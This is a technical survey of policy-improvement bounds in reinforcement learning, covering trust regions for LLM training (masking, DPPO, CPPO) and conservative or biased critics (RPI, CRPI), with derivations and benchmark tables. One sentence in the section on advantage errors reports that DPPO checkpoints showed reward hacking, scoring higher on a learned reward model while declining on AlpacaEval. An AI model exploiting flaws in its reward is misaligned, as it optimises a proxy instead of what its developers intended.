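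$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{s_t\sim\pi'}[g_t(s_t)],\qquad L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{s_t\sim\pi}[g_t(s_t)].$$

Suppose that $R$ lies between 0 and 1 and that the two policies differ by at most $D_{\max}$ in total variation at every token. Advantages then lie between $-1$ and 1 and average zero under the old policy, so $|g_t|\le2D_{\max}$. By the coupling argument behind the TRPO bound, the two models write different text before position $t$ with probability at most $(t-1)D_{\max}$. The two averages of $g_t$ therefore differ by at most $4(t-1)D_{\max}^2$, and adding up the positions gives

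$$\big|J(\pi')-J(\pi)-L\big|\ \le\ 4D_{\max}^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-1)\ =\ 2T(T-1)D_{\max}^2.$$

The growth is quadratic because the drift at each token can combine with the drift at every earlier one. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the same bound by expanding the product of the tokens' probability ratios.

If $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence at any token, Pinsker's inequality turns the bound into $T(T-1)\delta$. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that for $T=4{,}096$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$, the error bound is 1,677, while the reward is at most 1. The predicted gain can't exceed $TD_{\max}$, which is 29 here, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement.

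The bound is loose, and the predicted gain can also be badly wrong. Suppose one token earns the full reward wherever it appears, the old policy never writes it, and a new policy writes it with probability $D$ at each step. The predicted gain is $TD$, because the prediction uses the old policy's states, which never include the token, and so counts the same reward again at every position. The actual gain is $1-(1-D)^T$. At $D=0.0071$, the total variation that Pinsker's inequality allows for $\delta=10^{-4}$, the predicted gain is 29 and the actual gain is almost exactly 1. The guaranteed gain is largest at $D=0.00006$, or one such token in about 16,000, where it is 0.125 and the actual gain is 0.22.

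### How far the bound can be tightened

Li, Liu and colleagues keep the same decomposition but measure the drift in the earlier text more carefully. The table gives the results for $T=4{,}096$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$.

| How the bound treats drift in the earlier text | Formula | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the total variation, with no cap | $T(T-1)\delta$ | 1,677 |
| Add up the total variation, capped at 1 | about $4T\sqrt{\delta/2}$ | 114 |
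| Add up the KL divergence, then convert | $\tfrac43T^{3/2}\delta$ | 35 |
| Use the KL divergence $K$ of the whole response, here 0.01 | $2T\sqrt{\delta K}$ | 8.2 |

The cap helps because the total variation between two distributions can't exceed 1. The third row uses the fact that KL divergences add up along a text. The KL divergence over the first $t-1$ tokens is at most $(t-1)\delta$, so the total variation is at most $\sqrt{(t-1)\delta/2}$, which grows with the square root of the length rather than linearly.

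The last row assumes that the average token drifts about 40 times less than the per-token limit of $10^{-4}$, because that limit alone allows $K$ to reach 0.41 and the row uses $K=0.01$. Also assuming a total variation of at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole response lowers the bound to 4.1. Another version of the bound multiplies the average drift at each position by the possible drift after it, which helps when a few positions account for most of the change.

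Even the smaller bound, 4.1, exceeds the maximum reward, although the paper describes its guarantee as non-vacuous. With $K=0.01$, the predicted gain can be at most 4.5, so the bound of 8.2 can't certify any improvement, and the bound of 4.1 could do so only if the predicted gain were near that maximum.

Bounding the possible harm is easier. Since the reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected reward can change by at most the total variation between the two distributions of whole responses, which is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. This bound is 0.07 for $K=0.01$, and 0.45 if only the per-token limit holds.

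Qi and colleagues also prove a bound that avoids the factor $T^2$. For rewards between 0 and 1, its penalty is four times the expected sum of the tokens' total variations. The predicted gain is never more than that sum, so this bound can't certify an improvement either. Achiam's average-divergence objective can't certify one in the discounted setting, for the same reason.

### Dropping whole responses

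The sampling and trained policies differ partly because training reuses each batch of responses for several updates. They can differ even with identical parameters, because the software that generates text rounds numbers differently from the software that trains the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used and change a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001.

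Removing such a token from the training loss doesn't bring the two policies closer together. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore propose trust region masking, which computes the KL divergence at every token and drops the whole response if any value exceeds a threshold. They reason that one large deviation makes the entire response unreliable as evidence about the new policy.

Dropping a response doesn't change the two policies either. As the paper acknowledges, the error bound requires the KL limit to hold in every context the model can reach, in which case the mask removes nothing. If the mask rejects even one response, the condition is false and the bound doesn't apply. Masking can still keep extreme ratios out of the gradient, and a low share of accepted responses is a useful warning sign. The paper recommends keeping that share above 70%.

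The mask also removes long responses more often than short ones. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the mask keeps 95% of 500-token responses but only 66% of 4,096-token responses. The paper proposes variants that average the drift over the response to reduce this bias.

The experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model, on maths problems and tested it on the 2025 AIME, a US school competition. Masking kept training stable, while PPO clipping made it less stable. The KL threshold was 0.05, 500 times the value in the worked example. At that threshold and 4,096 tokens, the bound that was 35 rises to about 2,600. Looser limits on the maximum and the average KL each failed alone but worked together. The paper shows these results as training curves and gives no table of final scores.

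### Limiting divergence instead of ratios

The probability ratio that PPO clips is a poor measure of how much the distribution has changed. In an example from Qi and colleagues, raising a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100 and triggers clipping, although this shifts only about 0.01 of the probability mass. Lowering a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 shifts 0.19 but doesn't trigger clipping, because the ratio of 0.81 is above the usual lower limit of 0.8.

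DPPO blocks an update only if it pushes the ratio further from 1 and the estimated divergence already exceeds a threshold. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. This never exceeds the true total variation, but it can miss changes among the other tokens. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about equally well.

One stability test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on 1,460 maths problems that it could already sometimes solve. Methods without a trust region collapsed, while DPPO reached nearly perfect training reward. DPPO also collapsed when it measured divergence from probabilities recomputed by the training software instead of those that generated the text. At most 0.5% of updates appeared to cause the instability. Blocking only updates that lowered the probability of a token in a poor response by more than 0.5 stabilised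 a method with no other limit.

In five larger experiments on Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO then outperformed GRPO, which combines PPO-style clipping with a group-average advantage, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. On a different task, the reward came from a learned model of human preferences. DPPO raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 59.4% to 80.9%, while GRPO raised it to 77.1%.

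*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* compares four divergences and three ways of estimating them on Qwen3-8B-Base. DPPO averaged 39.0% on four maths benchmarks and 53.8% on four coding benchmarks, while GRPO averaged 27.7% and 52.4%. The best combination of divergence and estimation method reached 41.5% on maths and 59.7% on coding. It multiplies the logarithm of the probability ratio by the token's old probability and limits the result to about 0.22. The paper's improvement guarantee still contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so it doesn't cover these undiscounted runs.

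Some of these gains seem to come from looser limits. For a token with an old probability of 0.01, the best combination's own limit never takes effect, so the ratio can rise to 10, the cap that the experiments applied to every method, whereas GRPO's clipping takes effect at 1.2. Qi and colleagues found that removing the clipping for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 was enough to make a 1.7-billion-parameter model learn faster. Most of their larger experiments used a total-variation threshold of 0.2, which permits the drop from 0.99 to 0.80. This threshold is more than 3,000 times the best step in the single-token example, so the finite-horizon bound can't explain why training works with it.

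### Stricter limits for early tokens

A change to the first token can affect everything after it, while a change to the last affects no later token. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, make this explicit. If $u_t$ is the expected total variation at position $t$ and $\ell$ is the limit at every token, the prediction error for rewards between $-1$ and 1 is at most

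$$4\ell\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(T-t)\,u_t.$$

CPPO changes DPPO in two ways. First, its limit on total variation is strictest at the first token and rises by 25% over the response, from 0.20 to 0.25 for the largest model. Second, it tightens the limit on the next token once the response's weighted average drift up to that point exceeds a second, lower threshold. This prevents a response from drifting by the full limit at every token.

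One of the smaller models uses a per-token limit of 0.15 and an average of 0.015. With these settings, the budget makes the error bound eight times smaller, but the bound is still about 360,000 for an 8,000-token response. The theory therefore supports the direction of the change without guaranteeing anything about the result.

The comparison below uses four Qwen3 models trained on about 17,000 maths problems, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens, or 16,000 for the largest model. Scores are average percentages on the AIME from 2024 to 2026.

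| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Masking by maximum KL | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Masking by average KL | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO's lead over DPPO is the most informative comparison because both used the same divergence estimate and base threshold. On the 1.7B model, the position-dependent limit and the running budget each helped on their own. Randomly shuffling the limits among positions gave worse results, which suggests that their order matters. Masking by maximum KL, the version closest to the theory, did worst on the largest model. Each method's score comes from the checkpoint that did best on these same tests, which inflates every score somewhat. Several of the differences are only a few points.

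### Errors in the advantages

The bounds account only for the drift between the policy that generated the responses and the policy being trained. They assume the predicted gain $L$ is known exactly, but in practice the algorithm must estimate it from a limited number of responses and rewards.

One option is to train a critic that predicts the final reward from the text so far. Qi and colleagues describe such critics as expensive to train and often noisy. GRPO and similar methods instead sample $G$ responses to the same prompt and use

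$$\hat A_i=R_i-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j=\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\Big(R_i-\text{average of the other rewards}\Big)$$

as the advantage of every token in response $i$. The other rewards don't depend on response $i$, so subtracting their average doesn't bias the direction of the expected gradient. Including the response's own reward only shrinks the gradient, by one-eighth for a group of eight. GRPO's original form also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much weight each prompt receives.

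The main problem with group averages is noise. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight responses fail in 66% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal. In a correct response, a mistaken step gets the same positive advantage as the step that corrected it, and only an average over many responses can separate the two.

A critic can reduce this noise but may be systematically wrong. If its advantages are off by up to $c$, the predicted gain can be off by up to $2cTD_{\max}$. For 4,096 tokens and a total variation of 0.0071, an error of 0.1 in the advantages can change the prediction by up to 5.8. The error bounds above do not include this term.

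The bounds also don't account for errors in the reward itself. In the preference experiment, later DPPO checkpoints scored higher on the learned reward model but lower on AlpacaEval, which the paper attributes to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward).

Smaller steps don't solve these problems. Halving the change at every token divides the original drift bound by four, but it halves both the predicted gain and the possible error from wrong advantages, so their ratio stays the same.

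## Improvement guarantees when the critic is wrong

The bounds for mixtures and trust regions limit the performance loss from visiting new states. They assume that the policy advantage $\mathbb A$ is known, at least up to sampling noise that more runs can remove. Deep reinforcement learning usually estimates $\mathbb A$ with the same critic used to choose the new policy, and misspecification can bias that critic no matter how much data is available.

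### A biased advantage estimate

Let $\hat{\mathbb A}$ be the critic's estimate of the policy advantage, averaged over the old policy's states, and suppose it is off by at most $\delta$. The true advantage is then at least $\hat{\mathbb A}-\delta$, and CPI's bound becomes

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left[\hat{\mathbb A}-\delta-\frac{2\alpha R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right].$$

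The right-hand side is positive for small enough $\alpha$ if $\hat{\mathbb A}$ exceeds $\delta$, and for no $\alpha$ otherwise. The best step is $\alpha=(1-\gamma)^2(\hat{\mathbb A}-\delta)/(4R)$, which guarantees a gain of $(1-\gamma)(\hat{\mathbb A}-\delta)^2/(8R)$. Kakade and Langford subtract the sampling error of their fresh runs in the same way. An implementation that uses $\hat{\mathbb A}$ instead of $\hat{\mathbb A}-\delta$ in CPI's formula takes a larger step. The drift penalty then cancels half of $\hat{\mathbb A}$, so improvement is guaranteed only if $\hat{\mathbb A}$ is more than twice $\delta$.

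Not every critic error contributes to $\delta$, because

$$\hat{\mathbb A}-\mathbb A=\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi_\mu}\sum_a\big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\big(\hat Q(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,a)\big).$$

As with a full greedy step, an error shared by all actions in a state cancels, and an error in a state where the two policies agree has no effect. The remaining error need not shrink as the policy improves, but the available advantage does, so at some point $\hat{\mathbb A}$ is likely to fall below $\delta$. Kakade and Langford describe a similar "breaking point", where the greedy chooser can no longer guarantee a policy with a positive advantage.

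Past that point, the new policy's true advantage may be negative. If its estimated advantage is still positive, the true advantage is at least $-\delta$, so a small step lowers the return by at most about $\alpha\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Halving $\alpha$ halves the loss but can't turn it into a gain, because every mixture moves the policy in the same wrong direction.

### A critic with the wrong sign

In the two-room problem, suppose the current policy is optimal and the agent starts in the right room, where it stays. Staying is worth 20 and crossing is worth 16.2, so crossing has an advantage of $-3.8$. If the critic overestimates crossing by $\delta=4.8$, its estimate is 21 and the estimated advantage is $+1$, so the greedy policy crosses back and forth and earns nothing.

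| α | Gain predicted from the critic | Actual change in return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | 0.0125 | −0.047 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.38 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | −3.49 |
| 1.00 | 10.00 | −20.00 |

The top row uses the step size that CPI's formula gives for $\hat{\mathbb A}=1$ and $R=2$. If the estimate were correct, this step would guarantee a gain of at least 0.006, but the policy loses 0.047.

If the critic repeats its mistake and the agent mixes in the same share of crossing every round, the small steps only delay the loss that a full switch would cause at once. After 100 rounds, the policy crosses from the right room 12% of the time and its value has dropped to 16.0. After 1,000 rounds, it crosses 71% of the time and its value has dropped to 3.5.

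The delay can still be useful, because a policy that sometimes crosses also collects data on crossing, which may correct the critic. But this correction doesn't always happen. In *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, Sandhu and Parr (2026) trained PPO on a small four-room grid. The critic was badly wrong about rarely visited regions, and early updates made the policy avoid them. The agent therefore never gathered the data that would have corrected the critic, and performance collapsed around the 80th round.

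If the critic stays fixed, the total loss from repeated steps is bounded. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) considers a chain of small steps that all raise the same critic-based score. If the score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true objective for every policy in the chain, the objective can fall by at most $2\varepsilon$ from start to finish, plus whatever the optimiser's own errors add. The score's error counts once at the first policy and once at the last, however many steps lie between, but $\varepsilon$ has to be large enough to cover both. In the two-room example, a long run loses almost the full 20, so a fixed score that produced this loss would have to be off by about 10 for some policy in the chain.

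### Training the critic for the improvement step

Since $\delta$ ignores some errors and counts others, a critic with a larger average error can be the better guide. Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation and Theoretical Guarantees*, derive a lower bound on improvement that contains the critic's error explicitly. They also find exactly when some step makes that bound positive. Let $g$ be the gradient of the return with respect to the policy's representation, such as its action probabilities, and let $\hat g$ be the critic's estimate of it. For a policy stored as a table, with changes measured by Euclidean distance, the condition is

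$$\|\hat g\|_2>\|g-\hat g\|_2.$$

The condition $\|\hat g\|_2>\|g-\hat g\|_2$ is another form of the requirement $\hat{\mathbb A}>\delta$, since both require the estimated signal to exceed its error. When it holds, $\hat g$ is an ascent direction, because $g\cdot\hat g\ge\|\hat g\|_2\,(\|\hat g\|_2-\|g-\hat g\|_2)>0$. A critic that fails the condition may still improve the policy, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

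The smallest example has one state and two actions, worth 2 and 1. The critic has a single parameter $\omega$ and estimates the values as $-2\omega$ and $\omega$. If the policy takes the better action with probability $p$, least squares weighted by the policy's action probabilities gives $\omega=(1-5p)/(1+3p)$. At $p=0.1$ the estimates are $-0.77$ and $0.38$, so the policy shifts towards the worse action. The better action then gets less weight in the next fit, and the policy converges to the worse one.

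With $\omega=-1/3$, the estimates are $0.67$ and $-0.33$. Both are too low by 1.33, so the difference between the actions is correct. Vaswani and colleagues' training loss is zero here, because adding the same offset to every action's estimate doesn't change it. In a grid-world test with a linear critic, all the losses did equally well when the critic had 80 features. With 40 or 60, a squared loss on Q-values led to a suboptimal policy, while their loss always led to the optimal one. A squared loss on advantages, which also removes the shared offset, almost always led to the optimal policy too, so much of the benefit may come from removing the offset.

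Another option is to match the critic to the policy class. *Compatible features for Monotonic Policy Improvement* (Tomczak, Munoz de Cote and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions on the critic's features under which its approximation error doesn't bias the update of a TRPO-style objective. In the classical version for policy gradients, a least-squares fit leaves the critic's errors uncorrelated with its features, so the errors drop out of the gradient if the features match the directions in which the policy's parameters can change. Tomczak and colleagues point out that standard algorithms don't use such features and so are biased.

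Sandhu and Parr instead change where the data come from. Let $\hat{\mathbb A}'$ be the average of $\hat Q(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ over the states and actions that the *new* policy visits, and let $\varepsilon'$ be the critic's average absolute error there. The performance difference lemma gives

$$\frac{\hat{\mathbb A}'-\varepsilon'}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\hat{\mathbb A}'+\varepsilon'}{1-\gamma}.$$

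The distance between the policies doesn't appear in this bound, so even a full switch is safe if the critic is accurate on the states and actions the new policy visits. The accompanying method keeps the policy under evaluation fixed while a second policy collects the data and moves towards the greedy policy in PPO-sized steps. Once the critic's estimates stop changing much, the second policy replaces the first.

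Adding the method to PPO raised scores on 11 of 16 Atari games, with six significant gains and no significant losses at the 10% level. Policy updates were about twice as large on average as PPO's, measured by KL divergence. On continuous control tasks, the method's median score matched PPO's. The guarantee still assumes that the critic's error is small on the collected data. Stable estimates are only a proxy for small error, since a misspecified critic can converge to wrong values.

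### A critic that stays below the truth

Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Critics*, don't try to make the critic's error small. They control its sign. Their Reliable Policy Iteration (RPI) keeps the greedy step of ordinary policy iteration and replaces the fitting step. Given the current policy $\pi_k$ and the previous estimate $f_k$, it picks from the function class $\mathcal F$

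$$f_{k+1}\in\arg\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\|f-f_k\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad T^{\pi_k}f\ \ge\ f\ \ge\ f_k,$$

where the inequalities hold for every state-action pair. The next policy, $\pi_{k+1}$, is greedy for $f_{k+1}$.

Choosing the estimate *farthest* from the previous one looks odd, but the constraint makes it sensible. Suppose $T^\pi f\ge f$. As in the proof for exact policy iteration, applying $T^\pi$ repeatedly gives

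$$f\ \le\ T^\pi f\ \le\ (T^\pi)^2f\ \le\ \cdots\ \to\ Q^\pi.$$

Every allowed $f$ therefore lies between $f_k$ and $Q^{\pi_k}$, so moving $f$ away from $f_k$ raises it towards the true values. If $\mathcal F$ contains all functions and the norm grows whenever an entry does, the solution is $Q^{\pi_k}$, so RPI is the same as exact policy iteration.

The lower bound also survives the greedy step. Because $\pi_{k+1}$ is greedy for $f_{k+1}$,

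$$T^{\pi_{k+1}}f_{k+1}=Tf_{k+1}\ \ge\ T^{\pi_k}f_{k+1}\ \ge\ f_{k+1},$$

so $f_{k+1}$ is a lower bound on $Q^{\pi_{k+1}}$ as well. It satisfies the next round's constraints too, which means that the fitting step always has a solution. The estimates never fall, and they converge because they can't exceed $Q^*$. None of this requires $\mathcal F$ to be linear or to contain the true Q-function, only that it is closed.

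The *true* value can still fall, because the proof only guarantees that the new policy's value is above $f_{k+1}$, and $Q^{\pi_k}$ may be far above $f_{k+1}$. Suppose a problem has one state, $\gamma=0.9$, and two actions, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0.8. The current policy takes A and has value 10. The critic starts at $w=0$ and can only represent values of the form $(w,\,w+0.1)$ for (A, B), so B's estimate is always slightly higher.

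- In the first round, the constraint for A is $1+0.9w\ge w$, which allows $w$ up to 10. The constraint for B is $0.8+0.9w\ge w+0.1$, which allows $w$ only up to 7. RPI sets the estimates to 7 and 7.1, and the greedy policy switches to B. The true value drops from 10 to 8.
- In the second round, B is the current policy and its constraint allows $w$ up to 7.9. The estimates rise to 7.9 and 8, the policy doesn't change, and RPI is finished.

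The estimate for B rose from 0.1 to 7.1 and then to 8, while the policy got worse and stayed worse. An ordinary least-squares fit to the action the policy takes would have set the estimates to 10 and 10.1 and led to the same switch. But 10.1 is an overestimate for a policy worth 8, whereas RPI's 7.1 was a true lower bound.

Once the estimates have converged to some $f_\infty$ with greedy policy $\pi_\infty$, both the policy's value and the optimal value lie above $f_\infty$, so

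$$\|Q^*-Q^{\pi_\infty}\|_\infty\ \le\ \frac{\|Tf_\infty-f_\infty\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the example, the largest residual is 0.3, so the bound on the loss is 3. The actual loss is 2. For a general critic, the corresponding bound is almost twice as large, because the policy's true value could lie on either side of the estimate. Eshwar and colleagues also show that if $\mathcal F$ always contains a slightly higher function near $f_\infty$, the residual is zero for at least one state-action pair, which is a weak property in a problem with millions of pairs.

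Estimating values from below predates RPI. The algorithm in *Variance Reduced Value Iteration and Faster Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes* (Sidford, Wu and colleagues, 2017) starts with underestimates and only raises them, which keeps every estimate below the current policy's true value. But it stores a separate value for each state, so RPI's contribution is to make the argument work within a restricted function class.

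### Mixing with a lower bound

A later version of Eshwar and colleagues' paper adds Conservative RPI (CRPI), which fits the critic in the same way but mixes the greedy policy with the old one. To choose the mixing coefficient, it needs a performance difference lemma that holds for an estimate $f$ in place of $Q^\pi$. Let $\nu$ be a distribution over the first state and action, and let $d^{\pi'}_\nu$ be the resulting occupancy of state-action pairs. Define

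$$g_f(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\big(\pi'(a'\mid s')-\pi(a'\mid s')\big)f(s',a'),$$

which is the estimated advantage of the new policy's action one step later. The approximate performance difference lemma then states that

$$\mathbb E_\nu\big[Q^{\pi'}\big]-\mathbb E_\nu[f]=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{d^{\pi'}_\nu}[g_f]+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{d^{\pi'}_\nu}\big[T^\pi f-f\big].$$

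The left-hand side equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $T^{\pi'}f-f$, by the same telescoping argument that proves the ordinary lemma. Splitting $T^{\pi'}f-f$ into the sum of $T^{\pi'}f-T^\pi f=\gamma g_f$ and $T^\pi f-f$ completes the proof.

If $f$ is exactly $Q^\pi$, the residual $T^\pi f-f$ is zero, and the formula reduces to the ordinary lemma. For a general critic, the residual can have either sign, and its average depends on which states the new policy visits. RPI's constraint makes the residual nonnegative everywhere, so leaving the residual out of the formula, or keeping only a part that is easy to compute, still gives a valid lower bound.

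The rest follows the derivation for safe policy iteration. Let $\mathbb A_f$ be the average of $g_f$ over the old policy's occupancy when $\pi'$ is the unmixed greedy policy. Let $\bar D$ be the average total variation between the two policies in the states that follow, and $\mathrm{sp}(g_f)$ the span of $g_f$. Keeping the residual only at the first step gives

$$\mathbb E_\nu\big[Q^{\pi_{\text{new}}}\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_\nu[f]+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left[\alpha\,\mathbb A_f-\frac{\alpha^2\gamma\,\bar D\,\mathrm{sp}(g_f)}{1-\gamma}\right]+\mathbb E_\nu\big[T^\pi f-f\big].$$

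The best $\alpha$ for this bound is safe policy iteration's coefficient with $f$ in place of the true Q-function. CRPI also keeps the residual at the second step, which depends on $\alpha$ because the mixture chooses the second action. This adds a correction:

$$\alpha=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb A_f+(1-\gamma)^2B}{2\gamma\,\bar D\,\mathrm{sp}(g_f)},\qquad B=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\big[g_{T^\pi f-f}(s,a)\big].$$

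Here $g_{T^\pi f-f}$ is $g_f$ with the residual in place of $f$. $B$ is positive if the greedy policy moves probability towards actions whose estimates are especially pessimistic. The true values of these actions probably exceed their estimates by more than those of other actions, which justifies a larger step. CRPI drops $B$ if the formula gives a negative number, and it caps the coefficient at 1.

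The guarantee compares the new policy with $f$ rather than with the old policy. In the one-state example, $g_f$ is constant, so its span is zero and there is no drift to guard against. CRPI would therefore switch fully to B, just as RPI does. The estimated policy advantage has the wrong sign there too, at $+0.1$ when the true value is $-0.2$.

A guaranteed rise above $f$ becomes a real improvement only if it exceeds the average distance between $f$ and $Q^\pi$. With the simpler step $\alpha=(1-\gamma)^2\mathbb A_f/(2R)$, the rise is at least $\gamma(1-\gamma)\mathbb A_f^2/(4R)$. This is 0.0225 when $\gamma=0.9$, $R=1$ and $\mathbb A_f=1$, so the critic would have to be very accurate. The biased version of CPI's bound allows larger errors. If every estimate is too low by between 0 and $\varepsilon$, the advantages are off by at most $\varepsilon$, half the maximum when errors of up to $\varepsilon$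 can have either sign. A small enough step then improves the policy whenever $\mathbb A_f>\varepsilon$.

### How fast CRPI converges

With this simpler step, Eshwar and colleagues prove that CRPI's average loss, $L_k=\mathbb E_\nu[Q^*-Q^{\pi_k}]$, falls at a rate of $1/k$ until it reaches a neighbourhood of zero. The proof assumes nonnegative estimates and a norm that grows whenever an entry does. It also makes two stronger assumptions:

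- Every policy that CRPI produces gives an occupancy of at least $\Delta$ to each state-action pair that an optimal policy visits.
- In every round, one allowed function is at least as high as all the others at every pair, and it lies within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^{\pi_k}$.

The coverage assumption ties the advantage to the loss. If the policy is far from optimal, some of the pairs that an optimal policy visits must offer a sizeable advantage, and the current policy gives those pairs a share of at least $\Delta$. The guaranteed gain is quadratic in the advantage, so

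$$L_{k+1}\ \le\ L_k-\frac{L_k^2}{C}+b,\qquad C=\frac{16\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2},$$

where $b$ is $\varepsilon$ plus a small multiple of $\varepsilon^2$. While $L_k^2$ is at least $2Cb$, the quantity $1/L_k$ grows by at least $1/(2C)$ per round. This leads to

$$L_k\ \le\ \max\Big\{\frac{2C}{k},\ \sqrt{2Cb}+b\Big\}.$$

The constants are very large. A uniform $\nu$ over ten state-action pairs ensures $\Delta\ge0.01$ at $\gamma=0.9$, because the first step accounts for a tenth of the occupancy. With $\Delta=0.01$ and $R=1$, $C$ is 144 million, and reaching a loss of 1 can take up to 288 million rounds. The critic must also be accurate to within about $3.5\times10^{-9}$ for the neighbourhood to be that small. The bound improves on the trivial limit of 10 only if $\varepsilon$ is below $3.5\times10^{-7}$.

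The assumption that a highest allowed function exists also restricts the critic. State aggregation satisfies it because taking the larger of two allowed functions at every state-action pair gives another allowed function in the class. General linear critics and neural networks may not satisfy it.

### From exact constraints to a penalty

The exact algorithm requires the transition probabilities and one constraint per state-action pair. Eshwar and colleagues first tested it on inventory control, where a shop with room for 49 items decides each day how many to order. An item costs 5 and sells for 10, keeping an unsold one costs 1 per day, and demand is uniform between 0 and 49. The 50 stock levels and 50 order sizes make 2,500 pairs, which the linear critic represented with 50 random features. Over 500 runs of 50 rounds, RPI had the highest average final return and the smallest spread, ahead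 of TRPO and AMPI-Q, a form of modified policy iteration that fits Q-functions. AMPI-Q's estimates sometimes exceeded the optimal value.

The later version compares RPI and CRPI with CPI, safe policy iteration and AMPI-Q on inventory control and a 50-state chain walk. The chain walk extends Koller and Parr's four-state problem and gives a reward for entering either of two states, each a quarter of the way in from one end. Both problems are small enough for a solver to enforce every constraint, so the estimates in these tests are lower bounds by construction.

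A deep network can't satisfy a constraint at every pair, and the agent sees only sampled transitions. The later version therefore adds a penalty to the usual squared loss. With a bootstrapped label $y$ for each sampled pair, the critic minimises the average of

$$(\hat Q-y)^2+\lambda\max(\hat Q-y,\,0).$$

The proof doesn't apply to this loss, because the loss no longer requires the estimates to stay above earlier ones and the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ so that the Bellman constraint holds on only about 75% of samples.

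The penalty responds to noise in the labels as well as to overestimation. If a label is 0 or 10 with equal probability, its mean is 5, but the best fit is 4.75 at a penalty weight of $\lambda=1$ and 0 at $\lambda=100$, the highest the algorithm allows. If the labels have no noise and the network can fit them exactly, the penalty does not change the fit.

The experiments use this loss in DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, with no other changes. They cover five MuJoCo tasks in which simulated robots learn to move. The table shows final returns over five runs, with standard deviations.

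| Task | DDPG | DDPG with the RPI loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 257.6 ± 9.7 | 270.9 ± 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 564.8 ± 64.7 | 632.0 ± 50.4 |
| Walker2d | 200.3 ± 34.1 | 319.9 ± 17.1 |
| Ant | 182.8 ± 7.6 | 208.2 ± 73.5 |

On the fifth task, Swimmer, the two performed about equally. The gain on Walker2d is large and clear, but the gain on Ant is well within the noise. After an early phase, the new critic's estimates mostly stayed below the observed returns, while DDPG's were too high on most tasks. The comparison doesn't include TD3, whose twin critics were designed to reduce the same overestimation. In an earlier test on the simpler Inverted Pendulum task, TD3's estimates were also mostly lower bounds, but the RPI version learned faster.

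The first version of the paper used a different penalty loss, which pushes all estimates up and penalizes those that exceed the label. Over 25 runs, DQN with this loss solved CartPole in about 14,800 steps, the same as PPO, while standard DQN took about 30,100. The critic's estimate was below the measured return 99% of the time with this loss, compared with 47% for PPO and 23% for standard DQN. A follow-up, *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025), changed the networks, the pole and cart masses, and gravity in CartPole and Inverted Pendulum. The RPI version still reached a nearly optimal policy with few samples and more or less stayed there. Both are easy tasks with deterministic physics, where the penalty's sensitivity to noise matters least.

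### When the lower bound can't rise

RPI can also get stuck. In an example from Eshwar and colleagues, an agent in either of two states can stay for a reward of $-1$ or jump for $-2$ to a third state, where it receives $-10$ at every step forever. At $\gamma=0.9$, staying is worth $-10$ and jumping $-92$. The critic has one parameter, $p$, and estimates the value of staying as $p$ and of both jumping and the third state as $2p+15$.

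If the policy always stays, an ordinary fit to its data sets $p=-10$, which is exact for staying. The same $p$ gives jumping an estimate of $-5$, so the greedy policy jumps and the return falls from $-10$ to $-92$. RPI starts from $p=-57.5$, which gives estimates of $-57.5$ for staying and $-100$ for jumping. The third state's constraint prevents $p$ from rising, and RPI doesn't allow the estimates to fall, so they never change and the policy continues to stay.

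This is the best policy, so the only harm in getting stuck here is a poor estimate of its value. Starting with the policy that jumps would have been worse. For that policy, no $p$ satisfies the constraints in all three states, so RPI has no valid starting estimate.

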